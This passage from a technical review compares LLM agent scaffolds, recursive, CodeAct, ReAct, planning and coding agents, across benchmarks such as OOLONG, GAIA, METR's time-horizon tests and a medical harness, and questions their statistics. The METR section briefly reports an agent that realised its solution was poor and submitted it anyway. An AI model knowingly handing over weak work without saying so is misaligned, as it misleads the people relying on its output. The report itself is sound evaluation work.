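On BrowseComp-Plus, the scaffold answered 88.0% of the questions without sub-calls (depth 0). Adding sub-calls raised this to 91.3%, a gain of five questions out of 150, which is within noise. OpenCode, a coding agent that did not use the recursive scaffold, scored 94.0% when Zhang and colleagues saved the documents in a file. On CodeQA, too, most of the gain came from moving the input out of the context, which raised the score from 24.0% to 58.0%. No recursion depth added more than eight points to that.

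Code is good at this kind of search. The model can use it to find names and dates from the question, then read the surrounding passages and skip almost everything else, so a sub-call has little left to do.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.1. Offloading the input from the prompt to a file raised its score from 12.0% to 62.0% on CodeQA and from 0% to 84.0% on BrowseComp-Plus. These scores can't be ranked against the GPT-5 rows because the model is different.

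### Judging every item

Offloading without sub-calls did not help on OOLONG. At depth 0, GPT-5 scored 36.0%, compared with 44.0% when it read the whole input. Without sub-calls, the scaffold had to use keyword rules to classify the trivia questions. Such a rule can identify "What does IOC stand for?" as a question about an abbreviation. It will be less reliable on "What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.?" and "What is the Orange Bowl?", which both begin with "What is the" but belong to different categories.

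With sub-calls, the score rose by 20 points to 56.0%, a gain of ten tasks out of 50. This gain is about twice the standard error if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. Recursion at depth 1 had a smaller advantage over other methods, beating GPT-5 alone by 12 points and OpenCode by four, which is only two tasks.

The sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model can't explain the gain. But the prompts may explain some of it, because the instructions for depth 0 include a worked example of keyword search, while those for depth 1 include several examples of splitting a text and sending the pieces to a model.

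Zhang and colleagues removed CodeAct's search tool for the two OOLONG benchmarks. The four scaffolds that write code therefore form a fairly clean grid:

| | OOLONG, no sub-calls | OOLONG, sub-calls | Pairs, no sub-calls | Pairs, sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the context | 38.0 | 40.0 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Input in a variable | 36.0 | 56.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

Sub-calls added only two to four points when the input was in the context, but 14 to 20 points when it was in a variable. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues told the CodeAct agent to include all necessary data in its code, so it would have had to copy out each trivia question before a sub-call could classify it.

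This also means that recursion alone doesn't account for the 30-point advantage over CodeAct with sub-calls on OOLONG-Pairs, because about half of it, from 28.4 to 43.9, was already present at depth 0.

#### Long answers

OOLONG-Pairs also tests whether a scaffold can return a very long answer, which the recursive scaffold can do through a variable. This is probably why the recursive scaffold scored 43.9 at depth 0, while OpenCode, which could also run code on a stored input, scored 4.8. Claude Code with the input in a file scored 6.5. A coding agent that could submit a file as its answer might close much of this gap without recursion.

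The benchmark also has only 20 tasks, so a single task going from complete failure to a perfect list raises the average by five points. The increase from depth 0 to depth 1 is equivalent to about three tasks improving that much.

#### Full sub-agents on longer inputs

Lumer and colleagues tested full sub-agents on 199 tasks from OOLONG-Synthetic, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Their scaffold scored 81.36% with GPT-5, compared with 71.75% for a Codex agent, 64.38% for a recursive language model and 59.22% for GPT-5 reading the whole input. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their scaffold scored 89.77%.

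Lumer and colleagues took the scores for the three comparison systems from *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, a March 2026 paper by Cao and colleagues, instead of rerunning the systems. They calculated the confidence interval for the gain over Codex, 4.2 to 14.8 points, as if the Codex score were exact, so the interval is too narrow.

They attribute the gain to the scaffold because both systems used GPT-5. That is reasonable, but the scaffolds differ in their prompts and tools as well as in recursion, and the new runs used an extra GPT-5 call to put every answer into the required format. Without a version that has the same tools but no sub-agents, we cannot tell how much of the ten-point gain came from delegation. In the older scores, a single coding agent beat the recursive language model by seven points, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a small difference in the other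 direction.

With GPT-5, the scaffold averaged about 93% on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens but about 66% from 131,000 tokens upwards, where there were only 14 to 16 tasks at each length. Lumer and colleagues describe the gains over Codex as consistent across all lengths, but they have no Codex scores by length and compare each result with Codex's overall average. The scaffold with GPT-5 falls below that average at 262,000 tokens and at 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. Codex may also have done worse on these inputs, so the results do not show at which lengths the scaffold has an advantage.

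Among the common question types, the scaffold scored lowest on those that asked for a number, with 69.3% compared to at least 86% on questions about labels, comparisons and users. An answer off by one still gets 75% of the credit, so the lower score partly reflects small counting errors.

### Short inputs

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, recursion consistently beat GPT-5 alone only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. A model can read a short input directly, so a recursive scaffold adds chances for error without making the task easier.

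Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reran the recursive scaffold with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One test was a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which the model must find a number hidden in unrelated text. The other was OOLONG, with inputs of 1,000 to 65,000 tokens. Each score comes from one run of 20 tasks.

| Model and task | No scaffold | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
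| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden number | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, hidden number | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0% without the scaffold to 42.1% with it may show only that the scaffold improved the format of its answers. Wang presents the rise as confirmation of the original findings, but he explains in his debugging notes that DeepSeek had found the answers without the scaffold. It scored 0% because it wrote long explanations where the scoring program expected a fixed format.

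Kimi K2's fall from 86.6% to 60.0% is more informative, since the model could clearly do the task unaided. Formatting affected this result too, because under the recursive scaffold Kimi often returned a line of code that would have printed the answer instead of the answer itself. These errors are a real drawback of the scaffold, but better parsing or training could reduce them, and they do not show that Kimi judged the items less accurately.

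Delegation could not improve accuracy on the hidden-number task because both models already had perfect scores without it. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per task without the scaffold, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one failure at depth 2, it ignored the text and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20 and so on). The question asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a blank that the test program failed to fill in. This wording may have contributed to the mistake, although the model handled it correctly without the scaffold.

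### Deeper recursion

With GPT-5, allowing sub-calls to make further sub-calls mattered only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3. On the other three benchmarks, the changes beyond depth 1 were no larger than four points. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that also handled its own sub-calls, had much less consistent results:

| Recursion depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs (F1) |
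|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Going beyond depth 1 lowered three of the four scores. The two-point loss on OOLONG-Pairs is negligible, but the OOLONG score fell by 22 points at depth 2. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did best with no sub-calls, and each extra level lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its frequent syntax errors are part of the reason, which is probably right.

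The score on BrowseComp-Plus rose by 24 points, or 36 questions, which syntax errors can't explain. The gain may arise because a child at depth 1 can only read the text its parent selects, while a child at greater depth can search a batch of documents itself. The model would then have more chances to find a passage that the root missed. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and the prompt for greater depths also contains new advice on when to delegate, which may also have raised the score.

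Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", but his evidence is thin. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 solves just one fewer task out of 20 at depth 2 than at depth 1, and DeepSeek's largest loss is three tasks. The increase in running time is much clearer than the fall in accuracy.

### Steps that depend on one another

Judging trivia questions is easy to delegate because each question can be judged independently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) included tasks whose steps depend more on each other. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All set-ups had the same tools and total computing budget.

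The centralised team is most like a recursive scaffold because its orchestrator gives work to other agents and combines their results. Unlike a recursive model, the orchestrator can't choose to leave a task undivided. The table gives average success rates.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
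| BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |

Kim and colleagues usually report relative changes, including the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent. Scores rose with all three model families, from 46.5% to 79% for OpenAI's models, from 28% to 74% for Google's and from 28% to 63.6% for Anthropic's.

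A financial question can often be divided by source. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at the company's operations. A single agent tended to search these sources one after another and explore each too little.

In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the recipe was available immediately and every agent could see the inventory. Messages between the agents also used up part of the budget. All four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms, and the team whose agents did not communicate did worst.

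Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when tasks divide into parallel parts and hurt when steps must follow in order. These two cases fit that explanation but don't rule out others. The crafting example is short as well as sequential, and dividing a three-step task would make little sense even if the steps were independent. Kim and colleagues also identified the difference by reading the runs, without first measuring how divisible each task was. The complexity score they did calculate is almost the same for Finance Agent (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42), so it can't explain the contrast.

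#### When a single agent already does well

They also propose a simpler rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves fewer failures to fix. But the effect that supports this rule is no longer reliable in their strictest analysis, which accounts for having only six benchmarks. That analysis gives stronger support to a different claim, that teams do well on the tasks where a single agent does well.

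The rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of models and benchmarks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, although those runs also helped set the threshold and each used only 20 tasks. The rule can't be sufficient on its own, because a single agent averaged 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, and the centralised team still did worse.

#### Linked reasoning problems

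Delegation can work for steps that depend on one another if the parent passes on the right information. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems made from smaller problems whose answers feed into later ones. In some runs, they added hints on how to divide the work.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | Recursive, depth 1 | Recursive, depth 1, with hints |
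|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Recursion without hints raised the overall score by 12 points but caused large losses in maths and computer science. The text of the hints suggests a reason. According to the hints, trying to solve the problems with more work in the interpreter scores close to zero, and the root model must not write code that does the maths. Instead, it should list the steps and their dependencies, send each step to a sub-call, check the answer and copy it into the prompts for later steps. Steps that are ready at the same time can run in parallel.

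With these hints, the recursive scaffold beat GPT-5.2 alone in all five subjects. But the hints are effectively a detailed workflow for this type of problem, so the 65.6% doesn't measure how well a general-purpose scaffold does when it has to find its own method. Similar hints also raised the maths score of GPT-5.2 alone to 37.0%, five points above the recursive scaffold, but lowered its scores in the other subjects.

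It is also unclear how much of the gain came from sub-calls. GPT-5.2 alone had no interpreter, and a program can track a chessboard or check a logic puzzle more reliably than written reasoning can. A depth-0 version would have separated the benefit of code from that of delegation, but Zhang and colleagues did not report one for this benchmark.

#### Games, shops and websites

Household games and online shopping also have dependent steps. For example, an agent has to find a mug before it can clean it. Yu and colleagues compared ReCode, which expands a plan one function at a time, with several other methods on household games in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld. The table gives average rewards, which include partial credit in WebShop and ScienceWorld.

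| Model | ReAct | CodeAct | ADaPT | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.4% | 43.9% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 40.9% | 48.3% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.4% | 42.3% | 33.4% | 69.2% |

ReCode had the best average with all three models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest, ReCode's lead over ReAct was small and came entirely from WebShop, where ReCode scored 55.1% and ReAct 22.9%. In ScienceWorld, ReAct scored 18 points higher on familiar types of task and 12 points higher on unfamiliar ones.

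With GPT-4o mini, an average ReCode run also cost 79% less than a ReAct run and 84% less than a CodeAct run. ReCode's calls leave out the history, so its prompts do not keep growing as they do in a ReAct loop. Steps that depend on earlier results still work because later functions can read the stored variables.

The comparison doesn't show that recursion causes the gain, since ReCode also changes the action format and what information the model retains. ADaPT is recursive too, and it did worse than ReAct with all three models. In familiar ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek, ADaPT scored 32.9% and ReAct 90.7%. This is surprising because ADaPT first tries the task with ReAct and divides it only after a failure. False reports of success could explain the gap, as could Yu and colleagues' implementation of ADaPT.

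Liu and colleagues report the opposite order. In their ALFWorld table, which uses GPT-3.5, ReAct succeeded in 53.7% of games and ADaPT in 82.1%. Their own recursive method, REPL-Plan, succeeded in 97.0%, two games more than THREAD (95.5%). They did not include CodeAct in these comparisons.

Their tests on real shopping websites, with GPT-4o mini, show more clearly when recursion helps. A simple task was to add any laptop to the cart. A complex one was to go through the search results and add every printer that can print at least 12 pages a minute. The scores are percentages of what an expert achieved.

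| Tasks | ReAct | THREAD | REPL-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86.7 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| Complex | 17.6 | 0.0 | 39.6 |

On simple tasks, which take about five actions, REPL-Plan had no advantage over ReAct. On complex tasks it did more than twice as well, because it could write a loop over the products and start a sub-agent to judge each page. In one example, ReAct lost track of its progress and rechecked a product. THREAD also delegates, but it can't process long pages with code, and it failed even most simple tasks because the pages were 4,000 to 20,000 tokens long.

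In another comparison, Yu and colleagues tested two tasks with a simulated robot arm, picking up a cube and pulling one, in 50 attempts each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct succeeded in 40% of the picking attempts and 30% of the pulling attempts. A method that wrote the complete program before moving the arm, filling in missing functions recursively, succeeded in 82% and 44%. ReCode, which writes each part of the program when execution reaches it, succeeded in 90% and 100%. Dividing the work into functions may help in such tasks, but it also helps to see the result of one step before planning the details of the next.

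### Predicting a gain

The number of separate judgments a task requires is a better guide to whether sub-agents will help than input length alone, particularly when keywords can't replace those judgments. Sub-calls added 20 points on OOLONG, which has inputs of 131,000 tokens, but gained GPT-5 almost nothing on BrowseComp-Plus, which has inputs of at least 6 million. Complex shopping tasks and the large document collections in *MExAS* both require many judgments that keywords can't replace.

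Each sub-task also needs to make sense on its own. It can depend on an earlier step if the parent can pass on the result in a few words or a variable, as in the hinted version of LongCoT-Mini. Delegation is less promising when a child needs most of the history, or when explaining the sub-task takes as much effort as doing it. Sub-agents can add little when a single loop already does the task well, and a model that often makes errors in code or answer formats may do worse with the scaffold than without it.

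Judging by these results, delegation would help only modestly with the 40 customer letters, because a strong model can read them all directly with fair accuracy. A collection of 4,000 letters, or 3.6 million tokens, would not fit in GPT-5's context, so delegation would help much more. If the company only wanted to find the letter that mentions a particular order number, a text search would be enough for either collection.

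## Which scaffold does best when general agents face the same tasks?

No scaffold has performed best across all the models and tasks researchers have tried. Gaps of 20 points or more occur mostly when one scaffold suits the model badly, lacks a useful tool or lets runs end without an answer. When two scaffolds work well with a model, the difference between their scores is usually small and often within noise.

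Most of these comparisons involve variants of the ReAct loop. They can show what a planning step or a company's own coding agent adds, but they provide little evidence about CodeAct or recursion.

### Planning steps on GAIA

In June 2026, Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA after preregistering the hypotheses. The first is a plain ReAct loop. In the second, planner-actor-rater, a planner writes a short list of next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a single plan without using tools, and the plan is then carried out from a fresh prompt.

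Each of the five models attempted 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, three times in each scaffold. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It leaves out 314 of the 6,255 runs because an error in Anthropic's web tool ended them early.

| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
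|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The scaffold gap is the difference between a model's best and worst scores across the scaffolds. On Level 2 it was 28 points for Opus 4.7 and only 6 for GPT-5.5.

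The 28-point gap may be too high. All 314 excluded runs used one of the two planning scaffolds, and the error tended to appear after compaction had removed earlier links from the context. The excluded runs were therefore probably longer than average and on harder questions. Counting them as failures lowers Opus's score with planner-actor-rater to 69.8% and shrinks the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

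#### Failed predictions

Starace correctly predicted that at least one model would have a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1, where Haiku's gap was 25 points. The other predictions were less accurate.

The results only partly supported the expectation that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On Level 1, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap.

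Starace also expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. On Level 2, it beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the three Anthropic models, but the gains of 6 points for Gemini and 2 points for GPT-5.5 are within noise. Contrary to the prediction, Sonnet also gained on Level 1.

The last prediction was that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. With the faulty runs excluded, none of the ten combinations of model and level supported it. The test was weak because only 16 questions have such attachments, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

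#### Tool calls and costs

The planning scaffolds used fewer tool calls and less time per attempt on Level 2, averaged across the five models. The last column gives the share of attempts with a failed tool call that still ended in a correct answer.

| Scaffold | Tool calls | Output tokens | Time | Correct despite a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.0 | 4,800 | 151 s | 38% |
| Planner-actor-rater | 8.8 | 3,100 | 115 s | 57% |
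| Planner-then-executor | 6.4 | 2,900 | 93 s | 51% |

Gemini with planner-then-executor was the cheapest combination, at 14 cents per correct answer on Level 1 and 23 cents on Level 2, where it also scored highest. GPT-5.5 with the same scaffold cost 17 and 29 cents. Sonnet with planner-actor-rater on Level 2 was the most expensive, at $1.20, or 97 cents without the runs that hit the web error. Starace calculated these costs from token counts and list prices, so actual bills could differ.

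#### What the comparison leaves open

The ReAct agent used a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Searching with a browser may take several calls to open a page, type a query and follow a link, while a search tool needs only one. Some of ReAct's 22 calls and some of its lower accuracy may therefore be due to the browser rather than the ReAct loop.

The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them with each other is safer, and neither was better for every model. For Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5, the differences between them are within noise on both levels. Haiku did about 25 points better with planner-actor-rater, perhaps because the rater catches a weak model's bad plans and wrong answers. Gemini did 11 points better on Level 2 with planner-then-executor.

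Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, contrary to the registered plan. A separate planning step may matter less when a model can already plan in its own reasoning, so the gains could be smaller in normal use. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so some of the high scores may reflect memorisation. This matters less for the gaps between scaffolds, because a model could give a memorised answer in any of the three.

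None of the scaffolds was CodeAct or recursive. All of them could run Python, but only as one tool among several.

### Coding agents against simpler loops

In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into, beat a generic loop. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

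METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, the model gives strategic advice in one call, proposes actions in several parallel calls, and rates the proposals in several more. Triframe carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is closer to ReAct, with a better file-editing tool and much longer instructions. Claude Code is also a simple loop at its core, but it can start sub-agents to search code or plan.

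To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, a nearly even split. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be somewhat better for GPT-5, but the difference is not statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so each company's agent was compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the model. GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of the model, might make better use of Codex. METR considers this plausible but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

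The token budget was another possible problem. Opus could use 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 could use 16 million, in any scaffold. With Claude Code, Opus's score was still rising as the runs approached the limit, so it may have needed more tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate hardly changed.

Records of individual runs show some drawbacks of the companies' agents on fully automated tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus used most of the queries in a script without printing the results, so it learned nothing from them. In ordinary use, a person might have noticed these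 mistakes and stepped in.

#### Six frameworks with one model

Developers often build scaffolds with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and ways to direct it. In *Arena*, Milev and Kanagala (2026) tested six frameworks: Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph, AWS Strands, CrewAI and Google ADK. They gave each one the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same tools. The work is sometimes called the CAIS Arena, after the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems, where they presented it.

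The frameworks did about equally well on simple tasks. On harder ones, the traditional frameworks needed two to four times as much task-specific code to direct the agent, but this code didn't improve correctness. The Claude Agent SDK used the same generic loop for every task, and only the prompt changed.

This fits METR's finding that a simple loop can be enough for a strong model. But Milev and Kanagala used only three scenarios and one model, and that model comes from the same company as the Claude Agent SDK. A different model might need more direction from the code around it.

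### Scaffolds built for one benchmark

Prompts and tools written for a particular kind of task can still help. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On two benchmarks, they compared a scaffold designed for that benchmark with a generalist scaffold that used the same prompts and general tools on every benchmark.

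| Benchmark | Specialised scaffold scored higher | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 9 of 12 comparisons | CORE-Agent |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 11 of 12 comparisons | SWE-Agent |

The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. For Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, the leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores of 42.2% for $169 with CORE-Agent and 33.3% for $127 with the generalist. The scores differ by only four tasks out of 45.

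CORE-Agent and the generalist scaffold both use the smolagents library. The difference between them probably comes more from CORE-Agent's instructions for reproducing papers than from its loop.

Kapoor and colleagues had to drop a third comparison, on customer service, because they discovered after paying for the runs that the specialised scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

They also compared two specialised scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which controls a browser through code, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

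#### When the specialised scaffold falls behind

A specialised scaffold can also become a poor fit for newer models. CORE-Agent had been the leaderboard's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code instead. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes the leaderboard team's check of his results.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
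|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. Running it with Claude Code also cost less, $87 instead of $169, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code, but each figure comes from a single run, so this smaller difference is much less certain.

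After the team corrected grading errors and removed a task that had become impossible, the score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code rose to 95%. The fair comparison is still 78% against 42%, because both scores use the original grading.

The team isn't sure why the gap is so large. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but may also hinder stronger ones.

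METR's results suggest that weaknesses in CORE-Agent explain at least some of the gap. METR tested the same model, Opus 4.5, and found no advantage for Claude Code over a plain ReAct loop. If Claude Code's design or Anthropic's tuning gave Opus a large general advantage, we would expect to see some of it on METR's tasks too. But those tasks were different, so Claude Code may still be especially good at reproducing papers.

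### Five scaffolds on medical tasks

*MedicalHarness* (Wang et al., October 2026) is the broadest test of complete scaffolds on the same tasks. It ran five open models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in each of five scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. Each combination attempted 107 tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total.

In the four kinds of tasks, agents calculate clinical scores from patient records, find facts in long patient histories, process collections of clinical data, or use a browser to work through hospital and insurance websites. Each scaffold kept its own prompts and rules, but all used the same model software, context window and one-hour time limit.

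Wang and colleagues split the average score of each set of runs into five parts:

```
score = μ + model + scaffold + interaction + run
```

Here μ is the average over everything. The model term is how far a model's average lies above or below μ, and the scaffold term is the same for a scaffold. The interaction is whatever remains when a particular model does better or worse in a particular scaffold than those two averages would predict. The run term is the difference between repeated runs of the same combination. Squaring each term and adding up the squares gives its share of the total variation:

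| Source of variation | Average share |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Scaffold | 12% |
| Interaction | 12% |
| Repeated runs | 18% |

On the browser tasks, for example, the scaffold's effect depended on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Code scored 26%, while no other scaffold scored above 3% and Codex scored 0%. With Qwen3.6-35B, Claude Code scored 47%, only slightly better than OpenClaw at 46% and Codex at 42%.

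The shares also depend heavily on the task. On long patient histories, the scaffold and interaction together account for 40% of the variation. On clinical data processing, where almost every combination failed most of the time, differences between repeated runs alone account for 40%. The choice of models matters too, since adding a very weak one would increase the model share.

Claude Code had the best average rank across the five models. On clinical calculations, though, Hermes did best with three of the models, and Claude Code and Codex with one each. The top scaffold had a statistically clear lead over the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the top scaffold was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

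### Runs that never produce an answer

Many of the large gaps in the medical study come from agents that gave no answer at all. Wang and colleagues checked this for ten combinations of model and task type, covering the calculation and patient-history tasks. In nine of them, the scaffolds differed more in how often they answered than in how well they scored on the questions that all five answered. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points, while scores on the shared questions usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

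With Qwen3.6-35B, ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of its 96 attempts at the calculation tasks, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced output that could be scored. These timeouts could make Qwen seem to reason worse in ZeroClaw to an evaluator who saw only the final scores.

Small details of a scaffold can cause such failures. Hermes hides its tools behind a search function to save context. When Wang and colleagues turned that feature off, Qwen's success rate on 12 browser tasks rose from 17% to 50%. Experiments with their own scaffold, MH-Lab, suggest why. After finding a tool through search, the model had to call it through a second function, `tool_call`, but Qwen tried to call the tool directly and the scaffold rejected the request. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on the calculation tasks, where it tripled token use but didn't change the scores.

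Very small models are especially likely to stop early. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared their own scaffold, designed for models that run on a laptop, with three existing ones. On 18 tasks with each of four open models, Mingbird averaged 0.886 out of 1, compared with 0.631 for Goose, 0.479 for OpenCode and 0.405 for agent-mini.

OpenCode called no tools in 21 of its 72 runs. With the smallest model, at about 2 billion parameters, 53 of the 54 runs in the three existing scaffolds stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. Mingbird runs six checks on the files the agent was supposed to produce and prevents it from finishing if they fail. In a separate test, turning off five of the six checks lowered the score by 0.152.

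These figures probably overstate Mingbird's general advantage. Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the tasks, ran each combination only once, and used Windows, while the other scaffolds are mainly for Unix-like systems. With a model of about 4 billion parameters, Mingbird led Goose by only 0.07, which is within noise. However, on 18 new tasks with the smallest model, Mingbird scored 0.845 and OpenCode scored 0.029.

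With GPT-5, OpenCode did about as well as Zhang and colleagues' recursive scaffold on BrowseComp-Plus, so it is not a bad scaffold in general. A strong model can decide when to use a tool and check whether it has finished, but a very small model may need the scaffold to make it do both.

#### A simple loop that avoids these failures

MH-Lab gives some idea of how far a simple loop can get without these problems. It is a ReAct-style loop that summarises old turns when the context fills up, shows the model its current plan and lists the tools directly. The table compares its average score on each kind of task with the best score among the five other scaffolds. All scores are out of 100.

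| Model and scaffold | Calculations | Patient histories | Clinical data | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, MH-Lab | 10 | 88 | 12 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, best of the five | 13 | 86 | 10 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MH-Lab | 14 | 72 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, best of the five | 16 | 80 | 5 | 26 |

With Qwen, the simple loop came within three points of the best alternative on every kind of task. With GPT-OSS-120B, it was eight points behind on patient histories and browser tasks, though repeated runs of the same combination varied by about that much. The comparison is slightly unfair to MH-Lab, which was limited to about 65,000 tokens of input per call and was compared with the best of five scaffolds each time.

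The loop's summaries and plan mattered mainly on long tasks. Without summaries, Qwen's browser score fell by 39 points because the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. Removing the plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's browser score by 18 points and shortened its typical browser run from about 176 turns to 63, but did not change Qwen's browser score. On the calculation tasks, which take far less context, removing either feature changed scores by no more than two points.

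## Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

The scaffold can matter more than the model when the models are about equally good and the scaffolds differ widely in quality. When well-developed scaffolds run models of very different ability, the model matters far more.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for the scaffold in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, changing the scaffold often moves scores at least as much as switching between frontier models of comparable ability. Their claim doesn't cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is much stronger than the rest.

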